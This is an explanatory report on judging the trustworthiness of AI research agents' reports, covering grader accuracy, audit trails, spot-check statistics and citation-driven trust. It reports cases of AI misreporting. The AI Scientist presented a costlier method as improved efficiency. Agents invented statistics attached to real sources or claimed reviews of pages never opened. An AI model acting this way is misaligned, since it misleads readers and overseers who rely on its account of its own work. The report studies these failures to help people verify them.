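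Scoring rules can also favor one side. Haque and colleagues based their criteria on what makes a good professional report, which professionals have practice writing. The legal graders used reference answers listing what a complete response should contain, so the lawyers may have lost points for being brief. Vals AI itself suggests this as one reason they scored lower, since their correct answers often earned only partial credit.

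### What judges prefer and what is accurate

A judge who prefers one report hasn't necessarily found fewer errors in it. Asai and colleagues measured both preference and citation quality on the same 108 questions. For citations, they combined precision P, roughly the share of citations that support their statements and are needed, with recall R, the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate support:

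F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The small OpenScholar model scored 42.8 out of 100 for citations, and the GPT-4o version scored 37.5. Judges nevertheless preferred the GPT-4o version's answers to the experts' in 70.0% of comparisons, compared with 50.8% for the small model. GPT-4o without search scored only 0.7 for citations. In separate tests, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. Judges still preferred its answers to the experts' in nearly a third of comparisons, and rated it highest of the three systems for organization.

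The judges spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, which is barely enough time to read two answers, let alone open their sources. Asai and colleagues examined 59 of the judges' explanations and found that 29% mentioned coverage as a key factor and only 9% mentioned citations. Coverage is a good reason to prefer an answer, but judges who don't check citations can't reward an author for accurate ones.

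Even the coverage ratings seem to have partly reflected a general impression. The full GPT-4o answers averaged 4.38 out of 5 and the shortened ones averaged 4.6, but a summary can't cover more than the text it summarizes. The 50 questions may have been easier than the rest, though.

Ratings of the human answers also changed depending on which AI system they were compared with. The published differences imply that judges called the same expert answers useful 83.6% of the time when comparing them with plain GPT-4o, but only 57.5% of the time when comparing them with OpenScholar's GPT-4o version. A score from such a comparison therefore reflects which answer looked better more than how good either one was.

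The judges' preferences are still some evidence of quality, because the judges knew their fields and could notice some false statements without opening a source. They also ranked the version with almost no valid citations last.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar mixture of strengths and errors in AI peer review. Scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one on 48.6% of the papers, and at least as good as the worst on 73.4%. The AI reviewers identified important problems at a higher rate than the best human reviewer. But they also made criticisms that the scientists judged wrong or unclear, and acting on those could make a sound paper worse.

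In the financial study, the mismatch between quality scores and accuracy was reversed. The analysts' reports got clearly higher marks than the agents', but their forecasts were no more accurate overall than the best agent's. A reader who mainly wants an explanation of the company should give more weight to the quality scores, and one who wants an estimate of next year's earnings should look at the forecasting record.

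Readers who don't know the field are in a worse position than these judges. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model to select the most relevant papers and review them in about 1,500 words. At first the review seemed competent, fairly accurate and broad enough to be well informed. Only someone who knew the field could see what was wrong with it, and fixing it meant reading the papers. Lay readers, who also tend to like citations whether or not they check them, would probably have accepted it.

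### Whether graders notice a change in quality

Graders that can recognize quality should notice when a report has been made worse. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested automated graders on this in November 2026. For each of 40 AI-written reports, they planned one better rewrite, one worse and one equally good. An AI system wrote them, and people confirmed that each had turned out as planned.

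The main grader scores reports individually, compares them in pairs, and checks some important claims against sources. A simpler grader uses the same criteria but scores each report separately.

| Actual change | Main grader was right | Simpler grader was right |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

The main grader recognized 80% of the improvements but missed more than half of the cases in which a report got worse. Its overall accuracy was 65%, compared with about a third for giving the same verdict every time. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues chose the cutoff for a tie using the same rewrites they used to test the graders.

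The main grader's accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. On the quality that each rewrite was meant to change or preserve, the grader was right in 21 of 25 cases for readability but only 8 of 18 for evidence. The rewrites mostly kept the original facts and topics, so the test doesn't show whether the grader would notice a false number or a missing trial, which are the errors and omissions that matter most for the first premise.

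The same method can look much better when the test is agreement with human preferences. With a stronger model, it matched one reviewer's choice between two AI reports in 69 of 80 cases. It also matched 69 when Wu and colleagues withheld from its scoring the results of checks on whether the sources supported the claims. The reviewer and the grader agreed least when judging evidence, at 59%.

People may notice damage that automated graders miss, but they also miss many errors. Working alone, the specialists in the *DeepFact* study missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, even though their task was to check individual claims. Someone comparing two whole reports in five minutes would probably catch fewer.

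The choice of automated grader can also change the result. In a small trial by Haque and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons between financial reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%. The researchers then used GPT-5 for the full study. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.47 between automated and expert judgments of literature reviews, with the worst agreement on qualities such as structure and suggestions for further research. The order of the reports can also matter. When Wu and colleagues swapped two reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its choice of winner 15% of the time and GPT-5.5 6% of the time.

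The evidence that the analysts won therefore depends on a grader that agrees with experts fairly often but not always. The evidence that the lawyers lost is stronger, because at least two people graded each answer against a reference and a third checked any score of zero.

### Where the first premise holds

The first premise of the argument for greater trust is that AI reports of a certain kind have fewer serious errors and omissions than the human alternative. This is best supported for legal research questions with a findable answer, usually in one jurisdiction, when the alternative is an average lawyer working without AI or supervision. Every AI product tested beat the lawyers on accuracy, which made up half of the score.

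Even there, average scores don't show how many serious errors each side made. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, so they may have had fewer complete failures despite their lower average. In some of the AI failures, the product returned nothing, which a user would have noticed immediately. A confident answer that deserved a zero would be much worse, and the published averages don't separate the two.

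Evidence also supports the premise for narrow parts of research. PaperQA2 cited its sources more faithfully than Wikipedia did, and otto-SR missed fewer relevant studies than graduate-level reviewers when sorting a fixed set of records. Neither result covers a whole report that an agent plans, researches and writes by itself.

The evidence partly supports trusting AI more for short scientific answers. OpenScholar's answers covered more than experts' answers written in an hour, so they probably had fewer omissions. Asai and colleagues report that its citations were about as accurate as the experts'. But the judges chose the answers they preferred and didn't count serious errors, so their 70% preference for OpenScholar doesn't show that it made fewer of them. Someone who could ask an expert to spend a week on the question has even less reason to rely on that result.

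Existing comparisons don't support trusting AI reports more than human ones for full literature reviews, company research or the appraisal of medical evidence. They don't rule it out for current agents either, because newer models have replaced the ones that lost. A new comparison could quickly change this conclusion, but until someone runs one, the improvement is expected and not measured.

No study here compares agents with journalists or management consultants. Eastmere's council could reasonably use an agent to find out which towns have abolished bus fares and what each reported. Whether Eastmere should abolish its own fares depends on the evening buses, the passenger counters and how much the council is willing to spend. Nobody has shown that an agent would advise the council on that decision better than a consultant who can visit the depot.

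## Audit trails and spot checks

Suppose Eastmere's council has an agent's report on free buses. Tests of other reports give the councillors some idea of its quality, but this one may be better or worse than average. They can learn more by looking at how the agent did the work, or by checking some of the report's claims. Both are much easier with an audit trail, which is a record, made as the agent works, of the searches it ran, the pages it opened, the passages it used and the claims it drew from them.

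### What a useful trail contains

A good trail might hold these entries for the claim that free fares raised ridership in Eastmere by 23%. They are invented.

| Part of the trail | Entry | What a checker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | "free bus fares ridership increase", 3 March, 14:02 | The agent searched only for increases |
| Pages opened | The town's evaluation, 14:03, with a saved copy | The agent had the whole page, not just a snippet |
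| Exact passage | Both sentences, including the one on evening buses | The rise has a second possible cause |
| Link from passage to claim | This passage supports claim 31 | The claim goes further than the passage |
| Rejected sources | Studies of three other towns, "pilots too short" | The agent left out towns where nothing changed |
| Model version | The model and search tool in use that day | Whether published test results apply |

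The saved copy matters because web pages change and disappear. When Hirsch and colleagues checked citations, they used the copies in each system's log instead of opening the pages again, which avoided paywalls and altered pages. They also used the log to identify cited addresses that the system had never retrieved. Dates help in interpreting words such as "latest". *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, judges such words as of the time the agent wrote its answer.

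Many agents already log their searches, but few record which passage supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the whole trail as a network of sources, inferences and claims. Each connection has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a checker can trace a claim back through the connections to the original passages.

The AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, illustrates the need for audit trails. In one run, it was supposed to make training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Its paper still presented the result as improved efficiency. The logs contained the code and the results, but nothing linked them to that claim, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had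 gone wrong.

Numbers need a slightly more detailed audit trail. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing financial reports, records where in a source each number came from, what the agent took it to mean (including the company, period and unit), and whether the agent copied or calculated it. For a calculated number, the record includes a formula that software can rerun. Such a formula would have exposed the inconsistent job total in the airport report that Yu and colleagues examined. *NumTrace* also records the stage where a number first went wrong, but finding that stage requires the right answer, which ordinary readers don't have.

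### Why an account written afterwards isn't enough

An agent can also describe its own methods at the end of a report, but the same model writes that description and may include steps the agent never took. If Eastmere's page had failed to open, the log would show an error at 14:03, but the model might still write that it had reviewed the town's evaluation. The software that runs the searches should therefore write the audit trail, and the model shouldn't be able to edit it.

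Software can't record the model's reasons in the same way. The network that Rasheed and colleagues propose includes inferences, but a model has to put them into words. Rasheed and colleagues complain that the AI Scientist's interpretation of its results happened inside the model, where no log could capture it, but the same is true of any agent that fills in their network. A reader can still test whether a written inference follows from the passages, but it doesn't establish what led the model to its conclusion.

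A claim with no entry in the trail may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training. *AgenticFinBench* therefore checks claims against the agent's record and then against outside evidence, and counts a claim as hallucinated only if the record doesn't support it and the outside evidence contradicts it. Outside evidence confirmed between 43% and 91% of the claims that the record didn't support, so these would have been false alarms if missing support had been enough.

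### PRISMA and the records people leave

Systematic reviewers have the closest human equivalent. Their standard reporting guideline, PRISMA 2020, has a 27-item checklist. Authors should give their full search terms for every database and the date of the last search. A flow diagram shows how many records the search returned, how many the reviewers rejected at each stage, and how many studies were left. Authors should also name studies that seemed to qualify but didn't, and explain why they excluded them.

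In the earlier example of a search on bus fares, the diagram would start with 1,000 records and show that 64 passed screening. Another team could rerun the search and look at the studies the reviewers had rejected. The team couldn't trace a sentence in the discussion to a passage in a study, because PRISMA mostly documents how authors selected studies, not how they used them. Authors also fill in the checklist when they write up the review, but they have to log their decisions as they go because they could hardly reconstruct the counts from memory.

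PRISMA's counts would mean less for a research agent. Reviewers look at every record their search returns, whereas an agent may read only the first ten of thousands of results and stop. An agent's audit trail should separate the results it received from those it considered, and record why it stopped searching.

Other human authors leave much less of an audit trail. Journalists have notebooks and recordings, which they often keep private to protect their sources. Consultants' working papers usually stay with the firm or the client. An ordinary review article lists the papers it cites but not the ones its author rejected.

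Agents could easily keep better records, because every query and page already passes through software that can store it, while a person has to stop and take notes. But the council gains nothing from these records if the company that runs the agent doesn't share them.

### Tracing an error to one part of a system

Developers can find where an error began if they have a full record of what each part of a system received and wrote. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues did this for three open-source research systems. They started with a sentence in the final report whose citations didn't support it. An automated judge checked whether the sentence followed from the information given to the agent that wrote it, and whether that agent had carried over the right citations. If either check failed, they attributed the error to that agent. Otherwise, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the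 information and repeated the test, until they found a mistake or reached an original page.

One of the systems was Nvidia's AI-Q, in which searchers collect and summarize pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and a coordinating agent writes the report.

| Part of AI-Q | Share of its own sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
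| Researchers | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searchers' summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The coordinating agent made mistakes less than half as often as the researchers but caused most of the errors that readers would see. One reason is that many of the researchers' bad notes never reached the report. Another is that Hirsch and colleagues worked backward from the report and stopped at the first mistake, so they attributed an error to the coordinating agent even when a researcher had also erred. Fixing the coordinating agent alone might therefore remove fewer errors than the 84.7% attributed to it.

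They tried two simple repairs on 50 questions. One gave the coordinating agent short extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, with almost no change in the overall quality score. The standard errors were about 4 points, so chance could explain much of that gain. The share of citations that supported their claims also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction.

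The other two systems needed different repairs. In MS-Agent, a bookkeeping fault made some citations in the final report point to the system's own notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. A reader who checked only the reports would have found unsupported citations in both. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) argues for auditing the whole research process because the final result alone doesn't show which part failed.

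The tracing itself makes mistakes. Human annotators judged that the automated method located the supporting passages correctly for 75% of the relevant sentences. In a long chain of agents, one wrong step can misdirect the rest of the search.

### Reports built from recorded claims

Most agents write the prose first and leave others to trace its claims to sources. Some newer systems first store claims with their sources, then write only from those claims.

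*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes one such system, which was entered in a long-running series of tests for search technology. A model extracts single facts of at most 22 words, each with a pointer to the evidence that contains it. Each fact then becomes one sentence, which can use only that fact's citations. The instructions forbid merging facts. For Eastmere, the system might write that boardings on six pilot routes rose by 23% in the year after fares ended, and in a separate sentence that the operator added evening services on four of those routes.

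*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) applies a stricter version to statistical results. For each claim, its ledger lists the numbers, the direction of the effect, the strongest wording allowed and the forbidden phrases. In one example, an analysis found 10,041 links between variables, but only 8 remained after adjusting for body mass index. The ledger fixes both numbers, records that the adjustment absorbed the effect, and allows only cautious wording. The software inserts the numbers and the direction, so the writing model has little opportunity to present the 10,041 links as a discovery.

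ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter, two tools that also build reports from source-linked claims, cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Readers can't tell from this factor how many false claims remain, because a drop from 20% to 5% and a drop from 2% to 0.5% are both fourfold.

A report made of separate facts is easy to check but may not answer the question. The council wants to know what free fares would do, and no single passage contains the answer. Someone has to combine the evidence, and Kosmos was least accurate at that task in the audit by Mitchener and colleagues.

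The stored claims can be wrong as well. *AskChem* (2026) describes a collection of 2.4 million claims from chemistry papers, each with an identifier for the paper and an exact quotation. The paper notes that its checks establish traceability, not full correctness. *AskChem* also records 171,342 relations between claims, such as one contradicting another. Each relation joins two claims, so together they cover at most about one claim in seven, and a chemist who looks up a finding will often see no link to the results that dispute it.

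Rasheed and colleagues propose scores for how well a trail supports a report:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, which is close to what this report calls citation faithfulness.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between the sources that the report discloses.
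- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

In the paper's worked example, a report without recorded reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one based on the same four sources with its reasoning recorded scores 1 on all three. The paper doesn't measure these scores for real agents.

A report with excellent scores can still mislead. Suppose an agent searches only for "benefits of free buses", finds ten favorable studies and records everything it does. Every claim can be traced to a source that supports it, and the studies don't conflict, so the report has no disagreement to disclose. A councillor would see at once from the queries that the search was one-sided, but couldn't tell from the scores alone.

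### One hundred planted errors

An audit trail doesn't help if the person or program checking it misses the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI checkers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

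GPT-5.5, the best single system, caught 71 errors. The worst, a commercial review tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so adding a different model helped more than rerunning the same one.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting all its measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors picked whichever results looked best.

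The seven misses weren't bad luck. Litvak lists results for eleven versions of these systems, and the best missed 29% of the errors and the worst 70%. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number that got past all eleven would be

100 × 0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.015

The systems evidently share a weakness, and adding more of them may not fix it.

An audit trail can help a checker find some omissions. The list of rejected sources would include the three towns where free fares made no difference. That list couldn't include the Japanese drug trial, because the agent never found it. But a specialist who knew where such trials appear could spot the gap, because the list of queries would contain no search in Japanese or of that regulator's website.

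The test has limits. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments while catching 66 errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had flaws too. An AI judge decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only a few of its decisions. No one knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers. In a similar test in eight subject areas, which Litvak cites, 71.6% of the planted errors were found. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

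### How many claims to check

A reader who doesn't want to depend on AI checkers can do a spot check by hand, starting with a list of the claims. One sentence may contain several. The one about Eastmere claims that ridership rose by 23%, that the rise covered the whole town, and that free fares caused it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language model sensible instructions for listing claims, telling it to split compound sentences and preserve negations, comparisons, quantities and expressions of doubt.

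The reader should then choose claims at random. Checking the ones that look suspicious may turn up more errors, but the reader can't use the result to estimate the error rate in the rest.

If a share p of the claims are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the reader checks n claims and finds no errors. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

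p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ten clean checks therefore rule out only error rates above about 26%. Thirty-six clean checks lower that bound to just below 8.0%, the average rate of major errors in medical quotations. For a report with 200 claims, 33 clean checks are enough, because they cover about a sixth of the claims.

These figures hold only if the reader notices every error. Someone who notices only 60% of errors sees them at a rate of 0.6p, and needs 61 clean checks to bring the upper bound on p below 8.0%. A 60% detection rate may be realistic, since the specialists tested by Huang and colleagues judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly when working alone.

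If the reader finds one major error, they need more checks, 58 in total if detection is perfect. They have to set the number in advance, because a reader who keeps checking until the result looks good enough will pass too many bad reports.

| True major-error rate | Chance of finding an error in 10 checks | Chance that 36 checks are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 4% | 34% | 23% |
| 8% | 57% | 5% |
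| 20% | 89% | 0.03% |

A few checks can expose a very bad report, but they seldom prove that a report is better than a human one. An AI report with half the human error rate would fail the 36-claim test about three times in four.

The comparison with 8.0% also assumes that this figure is exact and is the right standard. If the council wanted to compare the agent with a particular consultancy instead, it would have to sample that consultancy's reports too. It would need about 550 claims from each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate from an 8% one, using the usual 5% two-sided test and the sample-size formula applied earlier to citation errors.

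Human annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence. At that speed, 36 claims would take six hours and 1,100 would take about 183. An audit trail that leads straight to the right passage should reduce that time, though nobody has measured by how much.

Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. That standard is odd for an agent that writes a report in ten minutes, since one careful check can take just as long. It would be more useful for the council to compare the time spent checking with the time it would need to do the research itself.

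**Because checkers raise false alarms, someone has to review each flag before counting it.** If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, the chance of at least one flag in 36 sound claims is 84%. In *YouRA* (2026), a paper on a research agent with traceable evidence, people confirmed 203 of 270 automated flags for hallucinations. This included 90% of the flags for invented methods, but only 52% of those for nonexistent citations.

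### Errors that come in clusters

Errors often occur together, because one misread page can produce ten false sentences. A random sample of claims from a single report still works in this case, but a reader who checks only one part can easily miss the errors. Suppose a report has ten sections of 20 claims each, and all 16 of its errors are in one section. A reader who checks every claim in one randomly chosen section has a 10% chance of finding any errors, compared with 83% for a reader who checks 20 claims chosen at random from the whole report.

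After finding one error, the reader should look for related ones. An audit trail makes this easy by listing every claim that came from the same page or the same agent. These checks help correct the report, but the reader should leave them out of the estimated error rate because they aren't a random sample.

Clustering matters more when people use a few reports to judge an agent. If they check m claims in each report, and the correlation between errors in the same report is ρ, then n checks are worth only about

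n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 36 checks from a single report are worth about 13. If they are all clean, the upper bound for the agent's reports in general is about 20%, not 8%. The comparison that needed 550 claims from each side would need about 1,070 with 20 claims per report, or 54 reports from the agent and 54 from the consultancy.

### Checking the claims that matter most

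A random sample is as likely to include a town's founding date as the effect of free fares, regardless of their importance. Suppose the recommendation in a 200-claim report depends on eight claims. A random sample of 36 claims will include only one or two of those eight on average, and has about a 20% chance of including none.

The reader should check all eight and take a random sample of the other 192. Financial auditors do something similar when they give large invoices a higher chance of selection than small ones. The two groups then need separate treatment. Say the reader finds two errors among the eight claims and none in 28 of the others. Simply dividing 2 by 36 gives an error rate of 5.6%, but this counts the important claims too heavily. Weighting each group by its size gives

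(8/200) × (2/8) + (192/200) × 0 = 1%

Most of the report's claims are probably accurate, but its recommendation may still be wrong. A council deciding whether to abolish fares should care much more about the two errors than about the 1%.

Checking a conclusion also requires weighing the evidence as a whole, since finding a matching passage is not enough. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a language model to state what a claim asserts, what the evidence as a whole establishes, and what the contrary evidence changes. The model then rates how much correction the claim needs, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete replacement). The claim that free fares raised Eastmere's ridership by 23% would need more than an added footnote, since the evening buses could explain part of the rise.

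Choosing the eight claims takes judgment. The report may also depend on assumptions it never states, such as the accuracy of Eastmere's passenger counters, and a random sample of its claims will never include them.

### Whether anyone will read the trail

One objection to audit trails is that hardly anyone will read them in full. Even the experts who judged OpenScholar's answers seldom mentioned citations, and busy councillors are unlikely to read hundreds of log entries.

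Readers can benefit from an audit trail without all checking it themselves. Most readers of Deloitte's report for the Australian government probably never checked its references, but they benefited when Chris Rudge drew attention to the false ones. A public report needs only one determined critic, and an audit trail reduces the work that critic has to do. This argument is weaker for a report that someone generates at home, because nobody else will see it.

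Software can read the trails of private reports and easily confirm that an agent opened a page and that a quotation appears there. Judging whether the passage justifies the claim is harder. *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of reasoning in research reports, found that ordinary AI judges could be swayed by superficial cues, so a neat trail might score higher than it deserves. Litvak's results suggest using several different models and having a person look for omissions.

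Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models would not make audit trails unnecessary, as some people expect, because users need to know which sources support which claims even when a report is correct. Better models would make spot checks less informative, because a reader has to check more claims to find an error when errors are rarer.

Readers could solve part of that problem by sharing their results. If 1,000 users of the same agent each checked three random claims, their 3,000 checks would be enough to estimate an error rate near 8% to within about one percentage point. At the annotators' speed, three checks would take each user half an hour. Users would have to report the claims they found correct as well as the errors, and start again when the company changed the model.

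## Signs of thoroughness that mislead readers

A councillor with no time for 36 spot checks will probably judge the report on free buses by its 40 pages, 120 sources and smooth prose. It used to be fair to guess from these that the author had worked hard, but an agent can now produce 40 smooth pages in minutes, whether its research was good or bad. Length, references and polish then become false signals of thoroughness, which raise trust whether or not the report is accurate and covers the subject well.

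### Why references used to mean something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed when a visible sign reveals a hidden quality. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. Education separates strong applicants from weak ones only if getting it takes less money, time and effort overall for the strong ones. If it takes the same for everyone, they all make the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

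In Spence's example, weak applicants are worth 1 to the employer and strong ones are worth 2. An amount of education y costs a weak applicant y and a strong one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Weak applicants don't bother if 2 − y* is less than 1, and strong ones do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y* < 2

At y* = 1.5, a weak applicant would get 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a strong one gets 1.25 by studying. Education then identifies the strong applicants perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example.

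References were a sign of thoroughness for a similar reason. An author who had read 60 papers could list them in an hour, while one who hadn't would have to find 60 plausible papers and write something about each, and a reader might still notice a mistake. A long report was hard to fill without material, and careless authors preferred not to spend time on polish. These signs were never perfect. Even in medical journals, where every article has a reference list, about one quotation in six is wrong.

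AI removes most of the difference in cost. If education cost both groups only 0.01y in Spence's example, every applicant would meet any threshold below 100 and nobody would meet one above 100, so no threshold would separate the groups. Demanding longer reports with more references therefore won't restore the lost information, and it gives readers more to read. This also applies to reports with a human name on the cover, because a careless consultant can use the same tools.

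Employers in Spence's model learn when a sign no longer predicts performance, because they see how well their hires do and revise their beliefs. Readers of research reports seldom get such feedback. Eastmere's council may never learn whether free fares raised ridership by 23%, so it could keep trusting long reference lists for years after they stopped being a good sign of thoroughness.

### What a reference list is worth

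A sign of thoroughness changes the odds that a report is careful, just as an expert's opinion changes the odds that a hypothesis is true. It multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of careful reports that have the sign divided by the share of careless reports that have it.

The figures below are invented.

| | Careful reports with a long reference list | Careless reports with one | Likelihood ratio |
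|---|---|---|---|
| When references took work | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| When any author can generate them | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 |

If a reader initially thinks a report is equally likely to be careful or careless, seeing the list should once have made them 80% confident that it was careful. Now it should make them only about 51% confident, so a reader who still multiplies the odds by 4 will be far too confident.

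A missing reference list is still evidence that a report is careless. In the second row, 5% of careful reports and 10% of careless ones lack the list, so its absence halves the odds that the report is careful. Having a list now hardly raises those odds.

Readers also tend to combine signs. If length, references and polish each had a ratio of 4 and occurred independently, together they would multiply the odds by 64. But they were never independent, because an author with time to spare could supply all three, and now one agent supplies them in a single run. Even if they were independent, three ratios of 1.06 would multiply the odds by less than 1.2. A long list of sources could even count slightly against a report, since Onweller and colleagues found that agents allowed to search more supported a smaller share of their claims.

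### How readers respond to citations

People still react to these signs when they choose between AI answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 from users who asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then fitted a model in which the odds that answer A beats answer B depend on the strength of the two systems and on a feature of the answers:

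ln(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in the feature)

Voters tended to favor longer answers (γ = 0.33) and answers with more citations (γ = 0.21).

An automated judge also sorted the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations helped a response win almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. On the study's scale, one more unit of either raises the odds of winning by roughly a third. Contradicting citations made no significant difference, so voters didn't reliably penalize them.

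These are correlations, so an answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because it was better in some other way. The judge may also have misclassified some pages. The votes weren't random, though. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Votes like these can also affect how future models write. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could use the data to train automated judges that approximate human preferences, perhaps combined with objective measures of citation quality. Without those measures, a company that trained a model to score well with such a judge would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as sound ones.

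In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether links raise trust in AI answers. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and randomly assigned them to see the text with or without links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but the researchers found no evidence that readers noticed the bad ones. Because each of these answers had only one bad link, the experiment doesn't show that readers would accept a list of entirely invented sources.

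One of Google's answers, to a question about how governments fight inflation, was wrong before the researchers made any changes. It included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

Li and Aral also tested a more useful feature, highlighting statements in green or orange according to whether web sources agreed with them, but it lowered trust by 0.16 points. A developer who wants readers to trust an agent would therefore do better to add links than to mark doubtful claims, even though marking them would make reports better calibrated.

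### One citation or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations linked to pages that Google returned for the answer, while others got random links from other participants' questions.

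| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised readers' trust about as much as five did, and the difference of 0.07 was far from statistically significant. The answers were very short, though, and readers might well be suspicious of a 40-page report with a single reference.

With adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher on trust than answers with none, and answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but ratings varied so much that chance could explain a difference of 0.13. They also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all their results look more certain than they are.

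Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. People shown five citations were more likely to check, with 59 of 101 looking at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw single citations. But people who looked at a random link didn't rate the chatbot's later answers lower, whereas a councillor who finds one irrelevant source among 120 should trust the other 119 less.

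The two experiments got different results on whether bad links matter, probably because one replaced a single link and the other replaced them all. A link about moon landings under an answer about mortgages is easier to notice than one dead link among several good ones. Research agents mostly make a less visible mistake, citing a page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. Neither experiment tested that mistake thoroughly.

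### Why researchers voted differently

Scientists seem harder to impress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and collected 20,832 votes from researchers. They estimated the same kind of coefficients:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
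| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15, with contradicting ones included |

Researchers liked longer answers but hardly cared how many citations they had. They favored citations that supported the answer and disliked those that didn't.

Readers with expertise may rely less on signs of thoroughness. *Signaling to Experts*, an economics paper, extends Spence's signaling model to employers who can partly judge applicants directly, some better than others. An employer who can read a programmer's code has less need of the diploma. Similarly, a researcher who knows the papers in a field may see that a citation doesn't fit without opening the cited paper.

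But expertise alone can't be enough, because the experts who judged OpenScholar's answers seldom mentioned citations. SciArena's design may have helped. Both models in each contest received the same 30 passages from the literature, so neither could win by finding more impressive sources. Zhao and colleagues also converted the answers to plain text, which removed bullet points and bold type. The 102 researchers in the initial phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

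Part of the difference may arise because SciArena grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. If researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations, the combined coefficient could be negative even if they didn't mind irrelevant ones. To test whether subject knowledge explains the difference instead, the same researchers could vote on questions far outside their fields. If they then rewarded irrelevant citations, subject knowledge would be the likely cause.

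Eastmere's councillors are more like the users of Search Arena than the researchers of SciArena. They know their town but not the literature on bus fares, so they are the readers most likely to be impressed by a long list of loosely related studies.

### Reports that vouch for themselves

An agent can end its report by saying that it has verified every source. Writing this takes no more effort when it is false than when it is true, so by Spence's test it is almost no evidence that the sources were checked. Spence notes that when people have little incentive to report truthfully, others have to get their information some other way. Readers of an agent's report could get it from an audit trail.

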